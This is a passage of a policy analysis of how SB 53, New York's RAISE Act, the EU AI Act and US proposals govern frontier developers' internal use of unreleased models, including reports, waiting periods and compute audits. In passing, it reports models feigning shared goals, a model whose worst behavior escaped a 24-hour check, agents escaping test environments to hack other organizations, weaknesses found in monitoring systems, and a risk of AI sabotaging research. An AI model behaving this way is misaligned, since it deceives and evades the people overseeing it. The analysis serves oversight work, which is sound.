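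This gap is limited because the word "extensively" appears only in the passage on what the framework must include about reviewing risk assessments. The duties to manage internal risks, send summaries and report incidents apply to internal use of any extent. A developer can therefore use the vague wording to avoid a review before staff start using a model, but not to avoid the summaries.

New York could fairly easily define "extensively", because its new office can write rules to implement the law. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to definitions each year, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so the state's Legislature would probably have to define "extensively" itself.

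RAISE is also limited to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A public release will normally reach New Yorkers, but a company could keep an internal model out of the state by restricting it to staff elsewhere.

The second gap is that the reports follow a fixed schedule while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains every day and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a report. One assessed model can also become several variants, each adapted to a different job. Because Anthropic kept training Mythos Preview during internal use, a summary from the first week would soon have described a version no longer in use.

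The third is that regulators depend on companies for their information. Neither state gives its officials a way to check whether a summary is accurate, whereas a nuclear power plant has government inspectors on site. New York officials will learn from the state's registration requirement which large developers operate there, but not which models those developers use internally, so they may not know that there is a model to ask about.

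Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold their written claims against them. That would deter false claims that someone was likely to discover, but it would do less to discourage a developer from filing an accurate report that left out the most worrying use of a model.

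### What a useful report would contain

Delaney and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote their guide to help companies satisfy both state laws and the European code of practice with one kind of report. They want developers to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that using the model internally is acceptably safe. The safety case should separately consider a model that misbehaves by itself and an employee who misuses one. For each, the developer asks whether the model or person has the means to cause harm, the motive to try, and the opportunity to do it without being caught.

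Arguments about means will weaken as models become more capable. Arguments about opportunity depend on controls that may fail, so they are most convincing when testers regularly try to defeat the controls. According to the guide, motive will probably matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' goals. The guide therefore recommends evidence on all three. Anthropic's 24-hour check failed to catch Mythos Preview's worst behavior, which supports that advice.

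The guide suggests that companies could provide much more evidence about internal use than the laws require. A company could report how much computing power it uses for experiments that AI systems designed, or compare what it spends on running models for research with what it spends on researchers' salaries. It could describe "honeypot" tests, which give a model an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave. The company would put details of how it guards against its own staff in a confidential annex, because those details could help a dishonest employee.

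For the timing, Delaney and colleagues propose three questions:

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a new way that makes its goals harder to check?
2. If so, does it undermine the last safety case? The developer should then send an update within 14 days.
3. If not, have three months passed since the last report? The developer should then send a routine one.

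In the example, officials would receive a safety case by about February 15, more than six weeks before the quarterly summary. That would largely close the second gap if developers judged their own changes honestly. The quarterly report would cover small changes that had added up.

Charnock and colleagues set out what developers should disclose about the models they use for "privileged tasks", such as research and generating training data. They list many items but give priority to four that they think would be valuable without costing companies much:

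- which worrying behaviors the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

They recommend a separate report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Putting the information in system cards would be easier, but reporting would then depend on releases, and work unrelated to a released model might never be reported. They also want companies to report a new privileged use even if the existing safety case covers it. They admit that frequent reports could lead companies to rush, and that revealing a shift of computing power to internal research could push rivals to do the same.

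Under the first question in Delaney and colleagues' guide, a model can drop out of the reports once it is released, if staff use the released version with the same safeguards. Charnock and colleagues' guide would keep a model in the reports as long as it does privileged tasks, even if customers can use it too. This second approach would be better for testing whether review increases internal use, because a researcher needs figures from before and after the release.

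Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use but decided this was a lower priority. That length of time would be one of the easiest figures to report. If companies gave just the dates of first internal use and first outside access for each model, researchers could measure internal-only periods without piecing them together from system cards and interviews.

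### Reports and enforcement in 2026

Companies can submit the confidential summaries to California through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but the public can't see there which companies have done so. Outsiders have learned more from voluntary publications. Anthropic published a general risk report in February 2026 and later published one on Mythos Preview.

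Some of the best evidence came from outsiders with access that neither law requires. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal risk across several companies. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic's own summary would probably have left these out, because the company didn't know about them.

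No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law mostly requires companies to follow plans they chose themselves. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but did not confirm an investigation.

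The Midas Project could make this complaint because OpenAI had released the model and published its safety plan. Outsiders would find it much harder to accuse a company of breaking its plan during internal use, because they may not know that the model exists. Enforcing the internal-use duties therefore depends mainly on officials and employees.

In September, Politico reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Besides SB 53, Bonta may be able to use the binding security commitments OpenAI made to him in 2025 in exchange for approval of its restructuring, or the state laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy that he mentioned.

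### Whether the laws make it less attractive to keep a model internal

The two laws are unlikely to lengthen internal use, because they don't make developers wait for a review before release. A developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release. The leading companies already publish system cards, so keeping a model internal saves them little work.

Keeping a model internal preserves secrecy. A company that releases a model has to publish its risk assessments, but a company that keeps the model internal shares only a summary with a few officials. This difference would have been much smaller if California had kept its earlier plan for public assessments of internal use. The confidential summaries reduce the advantage of secrecy only if a company cares what the officials think, and the officials have no power to stop it from using the model.

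The penalties are also small. A company just large enough for these duties takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue. A company can commit more than one violation, and an accusation could damage its reputation. But if Dean Ball is right about how much each week of sales is worth, or Patel about the value of using a model for research, a fine of that size won't determine what a company does with its best model. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects more broadly that "mere transparency is insufficient" for risks this serious.

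The $500 million threshold may even favor companies that release nothing. A company like Safe Superintelligence presumably earns far less than that, so it could train a frontier model and use it internally for years without publishing a framework or sending a summary. It would still have to report critical incidents, but neither law sets a civil penalty for companies below the threshold that fail to do so. A threshold based on computing spending would cover such a company while still exempting small ones.

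For now, the laws mainly give officials more information about internal use, though still not much. New York could go further without a new law, because its office is allowed to add reporting and publication requirements. It could require each large developer to publish a short quarterly notice saying whether its best internal model is more capable than its best public one and, if so, when staff first used it. Companies would then gain less secrecy by holding a model back, and the notice would reveal little that a competitor could copy.

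## The European Union: when the AI Act reaches a model that is not on sale

California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use. The European Union's AI Act does not clearly address it, so whether the Act applies depends on definitions that legislators based on product safety law. If the Act covers internal use, the European Commission can question a developer, demand access to a model and impose fines while only the developer's staff can use the model.

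*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) is the fullest treatment of the question. Pistillo, who also worked on Apollo's report, argues that the Act covers most internal use in Europe but accepts that the question is open.

### Models that go on sale later

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, took effect on August 2, 2025. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Commission presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must evaluate such a model, secure it, report serious incidents, and assess risks that come from its development as well as from its sale or use.

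*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says these duties start with pretraining. If a company eventually sells the model in the EU, the duties therefore also cover the period when it was used only internally.

A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. Suppose a company plans a 100-day training run that will use 10^26 operations at a steady rate. The model crosses the threshold on day 10, but the company knows beforehand that it will. The Commission could hear about the model months before staff start using it, whereas officials in the earlier California example heard 58 days after staff had started. A notice can fall due before training ends, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). But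 officials can't learn much from such an early notice about what the model will be able to do.

The Commission describes this duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". A company could argue that a model it never intends to sell in Europe needs no notice. The company's obligations for that model depend on whether internal use is enough to bring it under the Act.

### The argument for coverage

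The Act applies to companies that place an AI system or a general-purpose model "on the market" or put an AI system "into service". A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".

Suppose a Californian developer gives its engineers in Dublin a coding agent built on an unreleased model. Pistillo's argument then has four steps:

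1. The agent is an AI system, because the Act's definition is the same whether customers or staff use it.
2. By supplying the agent to its Dublin staff, the company puts it into service for its own use in the Union.
3. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.
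4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, although no customer has the model.

The third step is necessary because Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, mentions putting into service for systems but not for models. This step would bring most models that staff use for real work under the Act, since a model needs tools and permissions to do much of that work. Kwon and Casper also accept this route. Pistillo argues that without it, the Act would cover a company's internal use of narrow, weaker models but exempt its most capable ones.

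Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that "placing on the market" includes supplying a model for use in the developer's own business. EU rules on deforestation define commercial activity in roughly this way. But he concedes that this reading strains the phrase's ordinary meaning and leaves little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

### The argument against

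Recital 97 also gives companies their best defense. It exempts a company's own model when staff use it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines apply the same test. According to the law firm Freshfields, their examples of placing a model on the market include internal processes only if they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights in the Union. Pistillo quotes this example without the condition and mentions the recital's exemption only in a footnote, which makes his case look stronger than it is.

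The meaning of "essential" is debatable. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so a model doing that work looks essential to the company's products, while a prototype that a few researchers are trying out does not. Using a model to improve the training of its successor is harder to classify, because the successor may become a product but today's customers don't depend on it.

The test could also have odd results. A model that sorts job applications in Dublin plainly affects people's rights, so that use might be more likely to bring the model under the Act than automated AI research would, although Apollo was much more worried about the research.

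A company could also ask judges to give Recital 97 little weight. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to depart from them. Pistillo himself relies on this rule to reject a broad research exemption in Recital 109. Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market, and Article 3(63) defines such models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Without the recital, the Act might still cover the Dublin coding agent as a system, but the duties to evaluate the underlying model and report its incidents would be much harder to enforce.

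### The research exclusions

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. How long the exemption lasts depends on the dispute over own use. If giving the agent to Dublin staff puts it into service, the exemption ends that day. If internal use never counts, the exemption lasts until release, and a company could describe months of everyday work with the model as development.

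Article 2(6) has no such end date, but it is narrower. It exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A model that also writes code for products would not qualify, but one used only for AI research might, if that research counts as scientific. Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither.

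Pistillo looks for a definition of scientific research in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while developing a product or scaling up its production is a separate category. By analogy, a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior would be exempt, but an agent that makes the company's training runs more efficient would not.

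The analogy is helpful but far from decisive. Pistillo points out that some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous in scale. The EU's data protection law also defines scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work, and a developer would prefer that definition.

No court has settled any of these disputes. The Commission's guidelines explain how it intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The Court would also have to decide what "in the Union" means, including whether it covers a system that runs on American servers but is used by engineers in Dublin.

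### What the Code of Practice requires

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures. The Code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and several of its requirements have nothing to do with release:

- Developers assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life. They evaluate it again after large enough changes in the computing power used to train or run it, or in the tools it can use.
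- They continue to develop, use or sell the model only if they judge its risks acceptable.
- They treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.
- They report serious incidents, including major cybersecurity breaches, even if they never release the model.

The second requirement is close to a condition on internal use, because a company that judged the risks unacceptable would have to stop using the model as well as hold back its release. But Kwon and Casper note that each company defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable. A company could classify internal use as low-risk because its own staff control the environment.

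The incident rule looks broader than California's, which didn't cover the July breach of Hugging Face. But the Code applies only to models within the Act's scope, so a company could dispute whether the rule covered a research prototype it never meant to sell.

The most informative document is the Model Report, which contains detailed test results and describes the model's abilities. The company must also describe how it has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and how it plans to use AI in further development over the next six months. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would learn a good deal about internal use from these disclosures.

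However, the company must submit the Model Report only when it places the model on the market, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models formally begin then. Until then, the AI Office has mainly the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. Kwon and Casper conclude that European regulators may see a company's policies and its eventual accidents but not what its internal models can do.

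This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the argument from Recital 97. If a company places a model on the market by building it into a system for its Dublin staff, the Model Report should be due when those staff get the system. Kwon and Casper can be right on both points only if "placing on the market" has a narrower meaning in the Code than in the Act.

### Four months of internal use, with and without European staff

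Suppose a company that follows the Code starts using a new model internally on February 1, 2027, and releases it worldwide on June 1. The model is well above the 10^25 threshold, and staff use it to write product code and run experiments. In the first case, engineers in Dublin use it from the start. In the second, only staff outside the EU use it before June.

| | Staff in Dublin use it | No one in the EU uses it |
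|---|---|---|
| Does the company put a system into service in the EU on February 1? | Probably | No |
| Does it also place the model on the market that day? | Disputed | No |
| When is the Model Report due? | February 1 or June 1, depending on that dispute | June 1 |
| Do risk duties cover February to May, if the release goes ahead? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they cover those months if the company cancels the release? | Disputed | Probably not |

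The Commission has a fairly good argument in the first case, because the model writes code for products that customers use. If the Commission won, it would have a detailed report four months before the model's public release.

In the second case, the Commission could try to rely on Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems used abroad if their output is "used in the Union". In Pistillo's example, a company runs an AI research system overseas and shares the results with staff in Europe. Code that the model wrote in California might also count if it ended up in a product sold in France, but that argument is weaker. Even if the article applied, it covers systems, and the duties for the model itself wouldn't clearly follow, because Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market only when the company supplies or puts into service a system containing it.

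A company could therefore avoid most of the uncertainty by keeping a new model away from its European staff until release. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that it could cut off employees' access by nationality within hours, and doing so by office should be easier. A company that did this would lose some work from its European staff but could otherwise use the model as much as before. If a court ruled that the Act covers internal use, companies might move that use out of Europe without reducing it.

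The Act gives companies little reason to lengthen the internal-only period. They don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and they can write the Model Report while preparing the launch. Under the narrow reading, keeping the model internal postpones the report, and may avoid it altogether if the company never releases the model. Under Pistillo's reading, a company with European users would owe the report from first internal use, so holding back the release would not postpone it.

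### The Commission's powers and its inquiry

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand information from developers and fine those that give incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the answers aren't enough, or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including its source code.

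Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. For a company with $500 million in sales, that is $15 million, or 15 times California's maximum for one violation. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The Commission had already indicated that it might use these powers on a model the public couldn't buy. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that when Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. But Mythos Preview already had outside users, so this is only weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a purely internal model.

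By July 31, two days before its powers began, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had left their test environments and broken into other organizations, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). In August it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

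OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies test models in environments the models can't escape. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU organizations.

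On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, a story Reuters also carried. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

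Lawyers have objected that the research exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. The objection is more convincing for unreleased models, which include OpenAI's research prototype and, presumably, the Claude versions in Anthropic's break-ins. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the Hugging Face breach, was already public. If its release included Europe, OpenAI could hardly claim that its July tests of Sol came before it placed the model on the market.

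People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This theory relies on the duty to assess risks that arise in development, so it should be stronger for models that the companies went on to sell than for the prototype.

The companies may also have a defense based on timing, because the known break-ins took place before August 2, 2026. The Commission had promised that, for the year up to that date, it would treat companies that followed the Code as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. That promise wouldn't excuse a late incident report or a misleading answer after August 2.

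The Commission could therefore penalize either company on fairly narrow grounds, such as an incomplete reply or a poor risk assessment of a model already on sale, without deciding whether the Act covers internal use. To penalize OpenAI over the prototype itself, the Commission would have to argue that the Act covers a model that was never for sale, and OpenAI could challenge that argument in the EU's courts.

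## Proposals to review or delay internal use itself

The dispute over Europe's AI Act arose because legislators didn't clearly say what the law requires of a model that only its developer uses. American lawmakers, companies and think tanks are still drafting their rules, so they can choose which event triggers a legal duty. Most have chosen the model's release. The clearest exception is a set of principles that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published in November 2026.

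### Triggers in American bills and plans

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing program before deploying them, and it defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody. A company's staff could therefore use a model internally for a year without that use counting as deployment.

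*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the center-left think tank Third Way, argues for a mandatory check before a model's public release. If a model failed, the developer couldn't release it. Sexton wants evaluation to continue throughout development, but reviewers would decide only whether the model was safe to release. The plan sets no limit on internal use of a model that fails. Sexton also wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first. If they got a model before the check, the check would lengthen the gap between internal use and public release, but not the period when the model is used only internally.

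OpenAI proposed a weaker mandatory check in June 2026. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an assessment for the Institute for Security and Technology, that CAISI would evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline limits how long a review can extend internal use, but Khan notes that the check would be weak if CAISI lacked the capacity to keep up.

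OpenAI also wants CAISI to measure recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Officials would learn more about internal use from this than from a check on release, but there is no agreed way to measure it. CAISI would have to develop the methods later with the companies it was measuring.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Sexton, the government would license private auditors to verify developers' safety claims. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a release whether to block it. For internal use, this is partly an advantage, because developers wouldn't have to wait for a decision and the Secretary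 could act whether or not they planned a release. But developers would pay the auditors, who might hesitate to report a client.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, presumably the FRONTIER Act, which requires licenses and lets the Secretary act by emergency order. A court case could take too long if a dangerous model were already running on company systems, though a judge would be a better safeguard against a political decision.

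| Proposal | Trigger | What it means for a model in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Access outside the developer's custody | The limit on deployment doesn't apply yet |
| Third Way | Public release | Staff can keep using it, even if it fails the check |
| OpenAI | Release, with a deadline for reviewers | Staff can keep using it |
| FRONTIER Act | An auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary can suspend it |
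| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government proves such a risk in court | A court could perhaps block it |
| Amodei's principles | Start of training or internal deployment | The company must assess its risks, and the government can block it |

### Amodei's principles

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and called for testing like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Under the framework Anthropic published that month, an agency could block risky models, and developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, The Decoder reported. Developers would also hire an independent evaluator, with a rating and assignment system to stop them from choosing a lenient one.

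The November principles would require developers to assess a new frontier model's risks, including those from its alignment, monitoring and security, each time they began training it or using it internally. Developers would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block any internal training, internal use or release that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports these measures but thinks the overall plan would slow AI development too little and relies too heavily on action within the United States.

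Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the leaked draft would have overridden some state laws, but that in November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. State law matters for internal use because California's and New York's laws already cover it explicitly. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, neither will be in effect for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about the states and about liability. Under Amodei's plan, a careless company could still be sued even if it obeyed the new law.

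Amodei also wants every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access and judge its safety practices independently. Parekh says the proposal is modeled on bank supervision. Anthropic has already given such access to METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

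Embedded evaluators can examine a model before staff start using it, without waiting for the company to submit it, and can keep watching afterwards even if the company never releases it. Unlike customers, they can also see how much the model contributes to research. If officials accepted their findings, part of a pre-release review would be complete before it formally began. But until a law requires this access, a company can withdraw it, and evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share its outlook.

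Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed internal use. Amodei wrote that the company had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. CyberScoop doesn't name the model or give the length of the delay. The delay, like the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, suggests a developer can postpone wide internal deployment without stopping its safety work.

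### What a waiting period bars

Under Anthropic's experiment, staff can't use a new model for research to make future models more capable until 14 days after its training. Lotz reports that the rule covers each model that "advances the frontier". Parekh adds that staff can use the model for safety and security work during the wait.

Amodei wants the law to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for models with "significantly greater capabilities". A qualified agency could increase the wait substantially.

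Both rules leave most everyday work unrestricted. Under Anthropic's rule, for example, an engineer could presumably use a new model on its first day to fix a bug in a customer product, but not to design a training experiment. annawang's earlier proposal would instead delay internal deployment itself until after some days of safety testing.

Some work is harder to classify. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They devised this test for audits of computing power, but it could also work for a waiting period. The table applies both tests to some typical tasks.

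| Task for the new model | Anthropic's test: the aim | Dean and Larsen's test: the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Design an experiment to improve training | Barred | Barred |
| Generate training data for a more capable successor | Barred | Barred |
| Check the new model for deceptive behavior | Allowed | Allowed |
| Repair a security flaw in the company's servers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Develop a safety technique that also makes models more capable | Probably allowed | Barred |

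Anthropic's test is easier to abuse, because a company in a hurry could describe a good deal of research as safety work. Dean and Larsen's test would block some valuable safety research during the wait, which is a modest loss over 14 days but a larger one over 90.

A waiting period also needs a clear starting date. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but it kept training Mythos Preview after staff began using it. If the wait had started with wide internal use on February 24, 2026, researchers could have started using the model to improve its successor on March 10 under a 14-day rule, April 25 under a 60-day rule or May 25 under a 90-day rule. Anthropic's partners got the model on April 7, so under Amodei's proposed law they would have had it at least 18 days before Anthropic could use it for such research.

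*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes delays that apply only to internal use from "uniform" delays that also apply to outside users. If only Anthropic's staff had to wait, a competitor with access to Anthropic's newest model could use it for research before Anthropic could. Developers would have a reason to postpone a release until the wait ended, so a rule meant to restrain internal use could lengthen the internal-only period. A uniform delay avoids this problem, but developers would have to detect and block capabilities research by their customers.

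### How much a waiting period would slow AI progress

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's organization, has modeled how much a waiting period would delay two milestones. The earlier is an AI that matches top human researchers and can fully automate AI research, and the later is one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
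|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

For the longer waiting period, the forecasters assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls this assumption generous. Amodei's law would cover only significant improvements, so a company might get around it with many small ones, and the delay could be shorter than the one in the table. The 14-day figures are based on the rule staying in force throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. All of these medians come from wide distributions.

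The 14-day rule delays the automation of research by about as long as the wait, and the automation of white-collar work by about twice as long. This is probably because the delays compound. While people still do much of the research, they can keep using older models and lose only part of the new model's help. Once AI does nearly all the research, each generation has to wait before it can work on the next.

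Even the 14-day rule would slow progress much more than Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, which causes a delay of only two to three days in the same model. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, but the comparison still suggests that restricting how staff use finished models can slow progress more than postponing one training run while other research continues.

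Lifland would prefer a wait longer than 90 days. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* letting companies do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If METR's 110-day doubling time continued to hold, the newest model's time horizon would be about 1.1 times that of a model 14 days older, 1.5 to 1.8 times that of one 60 to 90 days older, and 5.6 times that of one nine months older.

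A nine-month rule would also delay when the AI doing a company's research could sabotage that research or shape its successor's goals. Lifland's earlier argument that checks at release come too late is based on this danger.

### Tying the wait to an outside review

A waiting period can also remove the research advantage that a developer might gain from a review queue. Suppose outsiders get a model R days after staff start using it, and staff have to wait W days before using it to improve future models. The company's researchers then have exclusive use of the model for:

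max(0, R − W) days

The table applies this to Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use, with and without an additional 30-day hold.

| Time before outsiders get the model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 42 days | 28 days | 0 days |
| 72 days, including a 30-day hold | 72 days | 58 days | 12 days |

The 14-day rule shortens the period of exclusive research, but a 30-day hold still adds 30 days to that period. Under a 60-day rule, the same hold adds only 12 days. Each further day of delay would add a full day of exclusive research, because the waiting period would already be over.

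Officials could instead bar a company from using a new model for capabilities research until they finished reviewing it. The company could then release the model and start using it for that research on the same day, however long the queue had been. Before then, staff could still use the model for safety work and ordinary engineering, so the rule wouldn't remove the other risks of a long internal-only period.

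Requiring a review before internal use would change the incentives of the company Patel describes, which values a new model more for research than for sales. If the company couldn't use the model for research without a review, it would want the review to finish quickly, and it would have to submit even models it never intended to sell. It could still keep the model internal after the review, but the advantage of doing so would come from its own decision.

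The main disadvantage is that slow reviewers would hold up research as well as sales. Companies would also have to submit research prototypes, and even a modest increase in submissions can make waits much longer when reviewers are already busy. A maximum wait of, say, 90 days would protect companies from an indefinite review. Any delay beyond the maximum would again give a company exclusive research time, so officials would need enough testers to make such delays rare.

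### Checking how companies use their computers

An outsider can easily check whether a company has released a model, but not whether the company has used it to improve the next one. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that regulators would need audited records of computing power to enforce almost any limit on AI research, including a delay to internal use. Without those records, staff could do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

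Dean and Larsen describe one possible form for the records, in which a company would log each job's computing time, the person or account responsible, the type of chip, and the model or code involved. For internal work by AI models, the company would also record any research experiments the models launched. AI systems and people would classify the work, an outside auditor would check the classification, and the company might publish the totals every two weeks. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it claimed had nothing to do with capabilities.

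Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional safeguards could reduce the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure. A small error in the total might not matter much for a limit on computing power, but it would matter more for a waiting period, because the crucial use of a new model could be a single experiment that took little computing time.

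The same records could support rules that don't depend on a model's age. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A company that postponed a release couldn't give its researchers much of the capacity reserved for customers. This would directly address the worry that review increases internal use, although some customers might not need more access to the older models.

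elifland and romeo compare waiting periods with a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research. They think the cap is as good or slightly better, because it slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more long-term and structural benefits. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two.

### Regular reports or a check at first use

Ryan Greenblatt, who objected to requirements due at release, also opposes tying transparency requirements to first internal use. He thinks the earlier deadline would make staff rush even more, because they would be waiting to use the model themselves. Companies also train and use models in increasingly complicated ways, so the moment of first use may be hard to define. He expects companies to resist having to disclose models before release, especially if their competitors don't have to.

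Greenblatt would rather have reports at regular intervals, even though a dangerous model could then be in use before the next report. In effect, officials would judge a new model partly on evidence about the previous one. He thinks this is acceptable if models improve slowly and smoothly and companies build in a safety margin, with precautions good enough for any model they have a reasonable chance of training within several months, ideally six.

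That margin becomes harder to maintain as progress speeds up. At METR's doubling time of 110 days, time horizons grow about 3.2-fold in six months. Greenblatt limited his objection to the period before AI progress accelerated rapidly and said companies would need to report more often afterwards. METR's October assessment, which found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, suggests that earlier period may be ending.

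Anthropic's experience gives some support to both sides. Its 24-hour check on Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behavior, but a quarterly report might have come weeks after staff started using the model. A company could do a short assessment before first use and leave the detailed findings for a regular report. Amodei's principles would allow this, since they require an assessment at first use but require public disclosure only of serious incidents.

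### Trade secrets and the boundary between testing and use

Evaluators with an employee's access would see research methods that competitors would want to copy, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Khan finds a similar problem in OpenAI's plan, which would let developers withhold material for reasons broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted version with a regulator, who could check that the public version was complete. This would help if the regulator could keep the material secure.

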